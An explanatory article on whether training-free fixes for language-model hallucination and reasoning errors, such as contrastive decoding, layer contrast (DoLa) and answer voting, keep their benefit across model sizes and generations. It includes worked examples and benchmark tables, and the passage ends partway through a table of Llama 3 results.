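# Do training-free fixes for hallucination and reasoning persist as models scale?

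## What is a training-free fix, and what would it mean for one to persist?

A training-free fix changes how people run a language model, to reduce the model's errors, without further training. A language model is a program that predicts text, and its behaviour depends on its weights (also called parameters), the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Training-free fixes leave the weights as they are and change the scores the model computes, the number of answers someone draws from it, or the wording of the request. Since they need no training run, researchers without a large laboratory's budget can invent and test them. Many of the best-known fixes date from 2022 and 2023, and their inventors tested them on models that are weak by the standards of 2026. How much of the benefit carries over to larger and newer models is an open question, and the answer depends partly on how one defines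 "larger" and "benefit".

### From scores to text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score called a logit. The probability of token *i* is then exp(s_i) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all tokens *j*, where *s* is the logit. Suppose a prompt ends "The capital of Australia is" and only three tokens matter: Canberra with a logit of 2, Sydney with 1 and Melbourne with 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%.

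A decoding method is the rule for choosing a token from these probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, here Canberra, so it produces the same text on every run. Sampling picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so it would choose Sydney in about one run in four. A setting called temperature adjusts the randomness by dividing the logits before they are converted to probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5 Canberra's share rises to 87%, at 2 it falls to 51%, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. With any of these methods, the program appends the chosen token to the text and the model computes new logits for the next position.

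Greedy decoding is repeatable, but its output can still be wrong. If Sydney had been the token with the highest logit, greedy decoding would have written it every time. Choosing the most probable token at each step also doesn't guarantee the most probable text, and even the most probable text may be poor. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch et al., 2024), a survey of decoding, illustrates this with a borrowed example of a coin slightly biased towards heads. The most likely single outcome of 100 flips is 100 heads, which is nothing like a typical outcome. Training-free fixes exploit the difference between what the weights make possible and what one decoding rule produces.

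A model gets its weights from training in stages. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a base model, which only continues the text it is given. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts the weights based on people's judgements of answers. A reasoning model is trained further, usually also with reinforcement learning, to write out its reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. Researchers first tried many of the fixes on base models, but the public now uses post-trained models almost exclusively.

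### Hallucinations and reasoning errors

A hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or unsupported by the material given to the model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if the date was known. In three attempts, the model gave three different dates, all wrong. The paper calls such errors extrinsic because they contradict the training data or the outside world, and calls statements that contradict the prompt intrinsic.

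Definitions of hallucination differ, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition determines what a benchmark measures. *HalluLens* (2025) compares a statement only with the training data or the input, so an answer that later events have made false does not count as a hallucination. By that criterion, a model that faithfully repeats a superstition from its training text is arguably not hallucinating, though it is under the broader definition above because the superstition is false.

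A reasoning error is a wrong step on the way to an answer, such as a bad inference or a slip in a calculation, and it can occur even when every fact in the solution is right. Longer solutions are more likely to contain one. If each step has a 95% chance of being correct, independently of the others, a two-step solution is right 90% of the time and an eight-step solution only 66%. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, observed that solutions that go off course soon become unrecoverable, because models at the time could not correct themselves. Reasoning models can revisit a step in their written reasoning, which reduces this build-up of errors but does not eliminate it.

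Hallucinations and reasoning errors overlap in borderline cases. Kalai and colleagues class a miscount of the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as an intrinsic hallucination, though counting letters is a small reasoning task. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists the two as separate limitations, and the distinction is worth keeping when judging fixes, because a model can redo a sum it got wrong but can't work out a stranger's birthday by thinking again.

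### Four families of fix

Contrastive decoding runs a strong predictor (the expert) and a weak one (the amateur), and chooses tokens to which the expert assigns more probability than the amateur does. The reasoning is that faults are more pronounced in the amateur, so discounting the tokens it rates as likely removes those faults from the output.

Layer contrast applies the same idea inside a single model, which computes its predictions through a stack of layers. The amateur is an earlier layer or a reduced copy of the model, and the difference between early and late predictions is meant to bring out factual knowledge.

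Self-consistency samples several answers to one question and returns the most common one, on the expectation that right answers will agree with each other more often than wrong ones.

Prompt fixes change only the wording of the request, for example by asking the model to reason step by step or to say it doesn't know when the answer is uncertain. When they work, it is because every probability the model computes depends on the preceding text.

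These families differ in the access they require. Anyone who can send a question to a model can vote over its answers or reword the prompt. Both kinds of contrast need the model's logits, and layer contrast also needs access to its intermediate layers. Welleck and colleagues noted in 2024 that commercial interfaces increasingly withheld next-token probabilities, for practical and security reasons. Outsiders can therefore test the contrastive methods properly only on models with public weights, and the strongest models have the least evidence about these methods.

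### The tests

Five benchmarks recur in the evidence. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) has 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, that some people answer falsely because of a misconception. TriviaQA (Joshi, Choi and colleagues, 2017) has 95,000 questions written by trivia enthusiasts, and it tests recall when the model has to answer without the accompanying documents. GSM8K (Cobbe and colleagues) has grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. MATH-500 is a random sample of 500 competition-style mathematics problems that were held back from training in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). It covers seven subjects and five levels of difficulty, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). GPQA-Diamond, used in Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026), has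 198 hard science questions with four options each, so blind guessing scores 25%.

TruthfulQA has two forms, and a fix can do well on one and badly on the other. In the first, the model writes an answer and judges decide whether it is true. "I have no comment" counts as true, so a model could score 100% by declining every question. For this reason, Lin and colleagues also report how many answers are informative. In the second, which is multiple-choice, the score depends on the probabilities the model assigns to true and false reference answers, so a model can't gain points by declining to answer.

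### Three things called scale

"Scale" may mean the number of parameters within one model family. Meta's Llama 2, for example, comes in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and comparing such versions is usually the closest researchers get to varying size alone. "Scale" may also mean progress from one generation of models to the next, which brings more post-training and many other changes. Or it may mean the computation used per answer, which researchers can increase without changing the model by letting it reason longer or by drawing more samples.

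Results along one of these lines need not carry over to another, as TruthfulQA illustrates. When Lin and colleagues enlarged GPT-3 from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, the share of true answers fell from 37.0% to 20.4%. They explained that a model that imitates human text better also imitates human misconceptions better. Part of the fall occurred because the small models more often said nothing of substance. The share of answers both true and informative rose from 14.2% to 18.2%, with little change after the smallest size. Further training changed the trend. In *WebGPT* (2021), a GPT-3 given a web browser and additional training gave true and informative answers more often as its size increased. The cleanest comparison is in an appendix to *TruthfulQA*, which reports multiple-choice results for an Anthropic model with and without a prompt for honesty trained into its weights. With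 that training, the model improved with size, though only at its larger sizes. Without it, the model got worse with size.

The effect of post-training on truthfulness also varies, and seems to depend on what the developers trained for. According to OpenAI's report, the base version of GPT-4 did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but improved greatly after RLHF. However, *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024) found that RLHF lowered multiple-choice accuracy on TruthfulQA by an average of 25% in the models it tested.

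A new generation of models can also differ from the last in ways unrelated to ability. OpenAI included part of GSM8K's training set in GPT-4's pretraining data, and GPT-4 scored 92.0% on the test, up from GPT-3.5's 57.1%. Some of that gain may reflect familiarity with the type of problem. Any fix tried on both models would have had far fewer errors to correct on GPT-4, and its inventor could not have determined why from the scores alone.

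The benefit of spending more computation on each answer depends on the task. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) found that, on problems a small model solves at least some of the time, extra computation could let it beat a model 14 times larger. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models on factual questions without access to documents. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting, but its accuracy barely changed. Several models gave more wrong answers when they reasoned longer, mainly because they attempted questions they had previously declined. Zhao and colleagues argue that this is expected because further processing by a fixed model cannot add information it does not contain about an arbitrary fact. The argument applies to every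 training-free fix that brings in no outside material, but not to problems whose answer follows from the question, where extra computation has helped.

Voting uses more computation per answer, so a study that compares votes on an old model and on a reasoning model moves along two of these lines at once. Althoubi notes that reasoning models in general also differ from others in training data, post-training, size and the way they split text into tokens. He therefore used Qwen3, an open-weight family whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing the weights. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) similarly separated size from post-training by running Llama 2 at three sizes, each with and without the post-training that turns it into a chat model. Such designs deserve more weight than comparisons between models that were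 current in different years.

### Four outcomes and three measures

The gain from a fix is the accuracy with it minus the accuracy without it, on the same model and questions. The gain persists if it grows or holds level as scale increases, in any of the three senses. Otherwise it can shrink but stay positive, vanish (become indistinguishable from zero), or reverse, meaning the fix lowers accuracy.

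The outcome depends on how the gain is measured. Points gained is the difference in accuracy before and after the fix. The share of headroom captured divides that difference by the room left for improvement, (after − before) / (100% − before). Gain per unit of extra computation divides the points gained by the additional computation the fix requires. Suppose a fix takes a vote over eight answers, seven more than usual, and lifts a weak model from 50% to 60% and a strong one from 95% to 96%.

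| Model | Before | After | Points gained | Share of headroom | Points per extra answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 50% | 60% | 10 | 10/50 = 20% | 1.43 |
| Strong | 95% | 96% | 1 | 1/5 = 20% | 0.14 |

The gain in points has shrunk to a tenth of what it was, from 100 errors prevented per thousand questions to 10. As a share of headroom it hasn't changed, since the fix removes one error in five from both models. Both measures are valid, but the share of headroom is better for judging whether the mechanism still works, while the gain in points matters more when deciding whether to pay for the vote.

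Althoubi withdrew, for this reason, a finding that voting helps non-reasoning models about three times as much as reasoning models. On MATH-500, reasoning models gained 1.1 points from going from one sample to a vote over eight, and non-reasoning models gained 3.5. But the reasoning models started at about 95% or 96%, so they had much less left to gain. Dividing each gain by the remaining headroom gives 0.250 for reasoning models and 0.249 for non-reasoning models.

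Headroom becomes unreliable near the ceiling. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that up to 2% of GSM8K's problems are faulty. If models can't be expected to get those right, the true ceiling may be as low as 98%, and a rise from 95% to 96% would then capture a third of the attainable improvement rather than a fifth. Chance also matters more. One point on MATH-500 is five problems, and for a model near 95% the standard error of a single score is itself about one point. On GPQA-Diamond one point is two questions. If a gain seems to vanish on a strong model, the test may have been too small to detect it, and if it seems to survive, that may be due to a few lucky answers.

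Fixes that look alike on the other two measures can differ in how much computation they add. Shi and colleagues found that contrastive decoding took about 1.4 times as long as greedy decoding, because a second, smaller model has to run alongside the first. A vote over twenty answers requires roughly twenty times the computation, although the samples can run in parallel, so the user need not wait twenty times as long. If each method gained one point, the vote would add nearly fifty times as much overhead for the same gain. Rewording a prompt adds almost no computation unless the new wording makes the model write more, as a request for step-by-step reasoning does.

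## Does contrasting a strong model with a weak one still help?

Researchers first used contrastive decoding to improve long passages of text, and later to improve reasoning. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) builds on the observation that small language models repeat themselves, wander off topic and contradict themselves more often than large ones do. If a large model (the expert) gives a token a much higher probability than a small model (the amateur) does, the token probably reflects something that only the large model has learned. A token to which both models give a high probability may be one of their shared faults.

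### The score and the plausibility constraint

In the original method, a token's score is the logarithm of its probability under the expert minus the logarithm of its probability under the amateur. Used alone, this score fails in two ways. It can reward a nonsense token that is very unlikely under the expert if it is even less likely under the amateur. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, "NetMessage" scored highest because the expert gave it a probability of three in a billion and the amateur gave it one tens of thousands of times smaller. The score can also penalise obvious tokens. After "unic", both models give a probability of about 99% to the token that completes "unicorn", so its score is almost zero and worse continuations score higher.

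The plausibility constraint deals with both failures. It removes every token whose probability under the expert is below a set fraction, α, of the top token's. Li and colleagues set α to 0.1. At that setting, once the expert gives one token more than about 91%, every other token is removed and the amateur has no effect. Without the constraint, the method's score on MAUVE, a measure of how closely generated text resembles human writing, fell from 0.92 to 0.01.

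O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used a form with adjustable strength, again only for tokens that pass the constraint:

score = (1 + β) × expert logit − β × amateur logit

This method ranks tokens by p_expert × (p_expert / p_amateur)^β. When β is zero, this is ordinary decoding. As β grows, the ratio dominates and the ranking approaches that of the original formulation. The following example uses β = 0.5, which makes the last factor a square root.

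| Token | Expert | Amateur | Ratio | Expert × √ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.456 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.566 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.000003 | 3,333 | 0.577 |

The expert alone would choose A. But the amateur favours A even more strongly, which lowers A's score, so the contrast chooses B. If β were 0.25, A would still narrowly win. C has the highest score of the three, but the constraint removes it because its 1% probability is below the 5% cut-off (a tenth of A's 50%).

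Li and colleagues measured the quality of prose, not its accuracy. On Wikipedia prompts, with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL as the strong model, human raters found the contrastive text more coherent than text from nucleus sampling (sampling restricted to the most probable tokens) in 71% of comparisons and less coherent in 20%. With the larger OPT-13B, the figures were 56% and 24%, and the preference for contrastive text was also weaker on news and story prompts. The two strong models come from different families, so size may not be the cause. Li and colleagues expected the method to improve with scale, because the contrastive text was more varied with the larger model.

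### Gains on word problems, by size

O'Brien and Lewis tested the method on LLaMA, the family of base models that preceded Llama 2. Their amateur was a 1.5-billion-parameter (1.5B) model with the same design and training data. They showed each expert eight examples with step-by-step solutions, then compared its GSM8K results with and without the contrast.

| Expert | Without contrast | With contrast | Points gained | Share of headroom |
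|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 10.7% | 14.3% | 3.6 | 4% |
| 13B | 17.4% | 22.7% | 5.3 | 6% |
| 30B | 35.3% | 43.1% | 7.8 | 12% |
| 65B | 51.0% | 56.8% | 5.8 | 12% |
| 65B, vote over 20 answers | 68.0% | 74.0% | 6.0 | 19% |

The gain persisted within this model family. In points it peaked at 30B, but as a share of headroom it tripled and then held level. The 65B model did better with a weaker contrast (β = 0.25), reaching 57.7%. The gain also remained after a vote over 20 sampled answers, so the two fixes don't simply correct the same errors. The small amateur model added only about 3% to the computation.

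O'Brien and Lewis also checked whether the benefit came from the plausibility constraint alone. The constraint can't help greedy decoding, since it never removes the top token, but it could help sampling by blocking unlikely tokens that might derail a solution. When they kept the constraint and removed the contrast by setting β to zero, single sampled answers improved but votes over several answers did not, so the improvement in voting came from the contrast.

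It is less certain how the contrast improved the solutions. O'Brien and Lewis sorted the errors on 100 questions by hand. With the contrast, there were fewer missing steps and misunderstandings but more arithmetic errors (8 instead of 4). The total fell from 54 errors to 52, which could easily be chance. In a much larger set of sampled solutions, the contrast reduced copying from the question. It gave no consistent benefit when the examples in the prompt lacked a chain of thought.

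The 65B model didn't improve on harder problems. Its score on MATH, the collection of competition problems behind MATH-500, went from 10.6% to 10.3%. O'Brien and Lewis suggest that the contrast can't help with problems far beyond the expert's ability, because it amplifies what the expert has learned and the amateur hasn't. A low starting score alone doesn't explain the failure, because the 7B model started from almost the same score on GSM8K and gained 3.6 points. The 65B model also lost 1.3 points on SVAMP, a benchmark of simpler word problems, where the three smaller models gained 3.4 to 4.2 points.

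Contrasting the two models made factual recall slightly worse, lowering scores from 72.2% to 69.9% on TriviaQA and from 60.0% to 57.8% on OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice science test. TriviaQA's answer key is incomplete, and when O'Brien and Lewis checked a sample of answers marked wrong, about half were right. Their corrected estimates still show a loss of about two points. One would expect this if the method strengthens reasoning steps, since a question about a single fact has none.

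### The choice of amateur

The amateur has to be weak, and its ability matters more than its number of parameters. When O'Brien and Lewis used LLaMA-7B as the amateur instead of the 1.5B model, the 65B expert scored 49.9%, below the 51.0% it reached alone. But when they used checkpoints of the same 7B model from 10% and 23% of the way through training, the expert scored 57.0% and 56.8%, about as well as with the 1.5B amateur.

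A second team, which developed the layer-contrast method described in the next section, had much less success when it ran contrastive decoding on the same LLaMA experts for comparison. It tried six amateurs of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters from two other model families. Only one of the 24 pairings beat greedy decoding on GSM8K, raising the 33B model (listed above as 30B) from 33.8% to 34.9%. With the best of these amateurs, the 65B model fell from 51.2% to 47.1%.

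One likely reason for the discrepancy is that the weights of the original 1.5B amateur are not public, so outsiders had to use substitutes trained on different data. But that can't explain all of it, because both teams also paired LLaMA-65B with LLaMA-7B, and one got 49.9% while the other got 44.0%. Their settings must have differed too, perhaps in the strength of the contrast. At β = 1, O'Brien and Lewis's own 65B result fell to 44.6%, even with the small amateur. If changing the amateur or β can turn a gain of six points into a loss of about the same size, the method needs tuning for each new model, and a published gain is weak evidence of how an untuned version would perform.

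The second team got better results on TruthfulQA. Using LLaMA-7B as the amateur raised the 65B model's share of true answers from 50% to 75%, but the model also declined to comment on 45% of questions, up from 19%. The share of answers both true and informative still rose, from 35% to 43%. The prompt offered "I have no comment" as a response, and the team suspected that the contrast had amplified the larger model's better grasp of instructions. If so, much of the apparent gain in truthfulness came from following the prompt more closely.

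### Contrast as extrapolation

Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, offer an account of why the gap between the two models matters. Suppose that a token's logit changes by a fixed amount each time the model doubles in size. Two models from one family then define a straight line, and extending the line predicts the logit in a model larger than either. Contrastive decoding does something similar: it takes the expert's logit and adds β times the difference between expert and amateur, which is a further step along the line. Chang and colleagues prove that, if the straight-line assumption holds, the contrasted logits are those of a larger, hypothetical model, apart from a change of temperature. In the form with β, even the temperature stays the same, and the hypothetical size works out as

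expert size × (expert size / amateur size)^β

For a 65B expert, a 1.5B amateur and β = 0.5, the extrapolated size is 65 × √43.3, or about 428 billion parameters. With a 7B amateur it is only about 198 billion, because the gap between the two models is smaller.

The GSM8K results fall well short of the formula's prediction that the contrast should make LLaMA-13B equivalent to a 38-billion-parameter model. LLaMA-13B scored 22.7% with the contrast, while the 30B model scored 35.3% without it. The formula also predicts that a 7B amateur should help less than a 1.5B one, but not that it should make results worse.

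Chang and colleagues attribute failures to tokens for which the straight-line extrapolation is wrong. In their example, the clues in a question point to "bees", and both models give that answer a high score, but only the expert also gives some probability to "invertebrates". Because the amateur's score for "invertebrates" is so low, the line for it rises steeply and overtakes the line for "bees", so the contrast picks the worse answer, an error they call "obvious blindness". This is more likely with a capable amateur, because it gets more of the obvious answers right and the contrast then penalizes them. That may be why LLaMA-7B did harm. The plausibility constraint helps only when the expert's probability for the rarer answer is very low.

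The account also gives a reason to use two models from the same family. If the models were trained on different text, the contrast amplifies the differences between those texts as well as the effect of size. This fits the second team's poor results with substitute amateur models.

The account's prediction for newer models depends on how fast the expert and amateur each improve. If they grow in proportion, the hypothetical model stays the same multiple of the expert's size, and the contrast should keep helping until no errors are left to correct on the test. If small models catch up with large ones, the gain shrinks along with the difference between them, and obvious blindness becomes a greater risk because the amateur is right more often. Post-training also complicates the prediction, though later results on Llama 2's base and chat versions help separate its effect from that of size. Chang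 and colleagues tested base models such as Pythia-6.9B and were unsure whether the curves in their improved method would still fit after instruction tuning or RLHF. They also noted that many model families have no model below 7 billion parameters to serve as the amateur.

*Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of the size of the gap in newer models. It compared the two models' probabilities for the token that the contrast ranked first, pairing Llama-3.1-8B with a 1B amateur, Qwen3-8B with a 1.7B amateur, and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with its base version. At 64% of positions, the two probabilities differed by a factor of less than 1.28, which changes a token's weight by at most about 13% at β = 0.5. At 19% of positions the factor was 2.7 or more, and most of the contrast's influence must come from these.

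These results don't show that the gap has closed, because most tokens in any text are easy to predict and there are no comparable figures for the 2023 LLaMA pairs. Liu and colleagues were also trying to speed up contrastive decoding without changing its output, so they didn't design their experiments to measure how much accuracy it adds.

### Contrasting answers with and without a document

Context-aware decoding uses the same formula, but one model serves as both expert and amateur. The expert's logits come from running the model on the question with a supporting document, and the amateur's come from running it on the question alone. Subtracting the amateur's logits from the expert's weakens the influence of what the model learned in training and strengthens the influence of the document. *Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) illustrates how a model can otherwise favor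 its training over the document. Given a document saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, LLaMA still answered that Argentina had won two, which was correct until 2022.

Their most demanding test was NQ-Swap, which replaces the true answer in a document with a different name and counts a response as correct only if it gives the new name. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

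| Model | Without contrast | With contrast | Points gained | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 13B | 18.8 | 36.9 | 18.1 | 22% |
| OPT 30B | 14.7 | 29.0 | 14.3 | 17% |
| GPT-Neo 3B | 19.1 | 41.2 | 22.1 | 27% |
| GPT-Neo 20B | 16.1 | 36.8 | 20.7 | 25% |
| LLaMA 13B | 11.7 | 36.7 | 25.0 | 28% |
| LLaMA 30B | 9.6 | 37.7 | 28.1 | 31% |
| FLAN-T5 3B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.9 | 7% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | 73.0 | 77.1 | 4.1 | 15% |

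In the first three families, which are all base models, the larger model did worse without the fix. Shi and colleagues suggest that larger models may rely more on what they have memorised. They also tested seven sizes of OPT, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and concluded that the gain on such conflicts grows with size. The table supports this less clearly, because between the two sizes shown, the gain grew for LLaMA and FLAN-T5 but shrank for OPT and GPT-Neo.

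The difference between base and tuned models is much larger than any effect of size. The instruction-tuned FLAN-T5 already gave the document's answer more than 70% of the time, and context-aware decoding added only 2 to 4 points. Even as a share of the possible improvement, its gains were smaller than those of the base models. On ordinary documents, where the document and the true answer agree, context-aware decoding lowered FLAN-T5's scores by 1.5 and 3 points while raising LLaMA's by more than 10. However, FLAN-T5 is an imperfect example because its tuning data included the questions used to make NQ-Swap.

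Newer models show a similar pattern. *Two Views, Two Strengths* (Lee, Park and Lim, 2026) tested context-aware decoding on six instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and four sizes of Qwen3 from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, with the reasoning mode off. On passages that contradict a memorised fact, the method raised the average score from 60.3 to 68.1. On ordinary passages, it lowered the average from 74.7 to 72.6 and spoiled 7.1% of the answers that plain sampling got right. The gain on NQ-Swap alone was 5.5 points, far below the 14 to 28 points for the base models of 2023, though the figures are not strictly comparable because the 2026 paper gave partial credit for answers that partly matched.

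The loss on ordinary passages may be avoidable. The usual contrast removes the document, which also means rewriting the instruction that refers to it. Lee and colleagues separated these two changes by contrasting the full prompt with one version that contained an unrelated passage and another that told the model to ignore the passage. They gave each contrast its own strength. This gained 7.2 points on contradictory passages and 0.8 on ordinary ones. With the same settings, it also beat the other methods on Qwen3-32B.

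This kind of contrast should plausibly last longer than one with a small amateur model, because the weaker side lacks a document rather than ability, so progress in small models can't close the gap. The same is true of variants for image-reading models, which give the weaker side a distorted picture. The fix can still become less necessary as models get better at using documents without help. How much it helps in practice depends on how often documents conflict with what the model has memorised. Someone who mostly supplies ordinary passages would lose accuracy with the original version.

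### Tests on reasoning models

The most direct test on reasoning models also weakens the model's input instead of using a smaller model. The method in *Thinking by Subtraction* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tracks the model's confidence as it writes its reasoning. When confidence drops below its recent level, the method computes a second set of logits from a damaged copy of the reasoning, in which placeholders replace the tokens the model was most confident about. It then subtracts these from the normal logits, using the same formula as before. It leaves the model alone at all other tokens, which avoids extra computation on the many tokens for which a contrast makes little difference.

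Tang and colleagues tried this on Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters and on a 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, using problems from four mathematics competitions. They report improvements of roughly 3–5% for the Qwen3 models from 4 to 14 billion parameters. These results on difficult problems are encouraging, but the tests are small. AIME has 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points.

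Other recent work uses contrast differently. *RAST* (2025) steers a model with the difference between a base model and its reinforcement-learning-trained version, and examines whether that difference carries over to models of other sizes. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) contrasts the post-trained and base versions of a model to write training data for other models. *LightReasoner* (2025) also uses the contrast beyond decoding, and notes that the original method needs a large enough difference in ability between the two models. Using contrast to produce training data may well be worthwhile, but it is not a training-free fix.

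No published test seems to pair a large reasoning model with a small amateur, the arrangement that worked for LLaMA. O'Brien and Lewis said in 2023 that the effect on larger, tuned models still needed study. The one tuned expert they tried, an 11B FLAN-T5, improved on GSM8K only from 16.4% to 17.4%. *Beyond Tokens*, a 2026 survey of decoding methods, still bases its discussion of reasoning on their results and on a 2024 variant that makes the amateur by degrading the expert. Testing a large reasoning model with a small amateur looks feasible with Qwen3, whose models range from under 2 billion parameters to 32 billion and more.

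## Does contrasting a model's layers still help?

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for decoding by contrasting layers, uses an early layer of the expert as the amateur, so there is no need to find a suitable second model. The same team's attempts to pair LLaMA models with small amateurs, described in the previous section, mostly failed. DoLa takes only 1% to 8% longer per token than ordinary decoding.

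### How DoLa chooses a token

These models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers, 32 in LLaMA-7B and 80 in LLaMA-65B. Each layer adds an update to a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and an output head at the top converts the final hidden state into logits. Because the hidden state changes gradually from layer to layer, the same output head can also be applied partway up the stack. The result, called an early exit, is the prediction the model would make if it stopped at that layer.

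Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State. The wrong answer, "Seattle", has a similar probability in every layer, presumably because it fits the sentence, while the probability of "Olympia" rises in the higher layers. If facts generally emerge in later layers, subtracting an early layer's prediction should make them more probable. Chuang's doctoral thesis, *Towards Factual and Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), describes the target as knowledge that the model already has in its weights but fails to use. DoLa can't correct a falsehood the model learned in training.

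For each new token, DoLa first has to choose an early layer. The candidates are the even-numbered layers in one part of the stack (a half for LLaMA-7B, a quarter for LLaMA-65B), and a trial on validation questions decides which part. Among these, DoLa takes the layer whose prediction differs most from the final one, as measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2

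Here H is entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it. The divergence is zero for identical predictions and reaches its maximum of 0.69 when they have no token in common. A large divergence means the model's prediction changed substantially after that layer, possibly because later layers added a fact.

In LLaMA-7B, the chosen layer depended on the kind of token. For ordinary words, the layer whose prediction differed most from the final one was the bottom layer 76% of the time. For tokens in names, it was the bottom layer only 36% of the time and the 20th layer or higher 59% of the time. The choice of layer also matters. On FACTOR, a test in which the model picks the true completion of a passage from four options, contrasting with a random layer gave worse results than no contrast at all for every model of 13 billion parameters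 or more.

DoLa then scores each token by the logarithm of its final probability minus the logarithm of its early probability. It uses the same plausibility constraint as contrastive decoding, with α at 0.1. Suppose the final layer gives Seattle 50% and Olympia 40%, and the early layer gives them 50% and 5%. The ratios of final to early probability are 1 and 8, so DoLa picks Olympia. DoLa has no β to give weight to the final probability itself, so a third token with 6% in the final layer and 0.5% in the early one would beat both, with a ratio of 12. The method therefore depends heavily on the early layer making sensible predictions.

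The last step is a repetition penalty of 1.2, which lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Chuang and colleagues added it after noticing that DoLa tended to repeat earlier sentences in long chains of thought. The penalty improved DoLa's results on reasoning tasks but made ordinary decoding worse.

### Results on the first LLaMA models

The table shows scores without and with DoLa. MC1 and MC2 are scores for the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA. MC1 is the percentage of questions on which the model gives its highest score to the one best answer. MC2 is the total share of probability it gives to the true answers. StrategyQA consists of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts.

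| Model | MC1 | MC2 | True and informative | StrategyQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 25.6 → 32.2 | 40.6 → 63.8 | 26.9 → 40.8 | 60.1 → 64.1 | 10.8 → 10.5 |
| 13B | 28.3 → 28.9 | 43.3 → 64.9 | 32.4 → 44.6 | 66.6 → 67.6 | 16.7 → 18.0 |
| 33B | 31.7 → 30.5 | 49.5 → 62.3 | 31.7 → 49.1 | 69.9 → 72.1 | 33.8 → 35.5 |
| 65B | 30.8 → 31.1 | 46.9 → 64.6 | 34.8 → 49.2 | 70.5 → 72.9 | 51.2 → 54.0 |

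Whether DoLa's gain persists with size depends on the metric. On MC1, the gain falls from 6.6 points at 7B to 0.3 at 65B, which is two or three questions out of 817, and at 33B DoLa lowers the score. On MC2, the gain is still 17.7 points at 65B, down from 23.2 at 7B, though part of it comes from how Chuang and colleagues computed the score, as a later section explains. They regard MC1 as less stable because a small change in probabilities can alter which answer ranks first. That is a fair reason to distrust the drop at 33B, but it doesn't explain why the only clear MC1 gain is on the smallest model.

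On GSM8K, by contrast, DoLa's gain grew with model size. It did nothing for the 7B model but added 2.8 points at 65B, closing 6% of the gap to a perfect score. O'Brien and Lewis gained about twice as much on the same 65B model by contrasting it with a small amateur model.

The open-ended gain stays between 12 and 17 points at every size, but in the larger models much of it comes from answering questions they would otherwise have declined. At 7B, DoLa raised the share of true answers from 30% to 42%, and nearly all answers were informative with or without it. At 33B, the share of true answers fell from 63% to 56%, but the combined score still rose because "I have no comment" responses fell from 38% of questions to 8%. At 65B, DoLa raised truthfulness by four points and cut refusals from 19% to 5%.

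DoLa failed on GPT-2 Medium, a model with 335 million parameters. MC1 and MC2 fell by about half a point each, and the two FACTOR scores fell from 41.0% to 22.2% and from 31.6% to 20.9%, both below the 25% expected from guessing. Chuang and colleagues suspect that such a small model knows too few facts for its layers to differ usefully. If they are right, DoLa needs a model above some minimum size to work, and one might expect it to do better on stronger models.

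### Results on Llama 3

In *PruneCD*, Yu, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran DoLa on three instruction-tuned models from the Llama 3 generation. They searched for DoLa's best layer range on each benchmark, so a poor choice of layers is unlikely to explain the results. The table again shows scores without and with DoLa.

| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true | 88.9 → 79.1 | 84.8 → 72.0 | 73.4 → 57.3 |
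| TruthfulQA, informative | 42.0 → 66.5 | 44.7 → 74.2 | 51.3 → 89.2 |
| TruthfulQA, MC1 | 38.6 → 38.7 | 31.0 → 33.2 | 26.8 → 27.3 |
| TruthfulQA, MC2 | 58.6 → 56.7 | 52.1 → 51.7 | 45.9 → 43.7 |
| TriviaQA | 67.0 → 67.3 | 52.3 → 52.3 | 33.4 → 33.4 |
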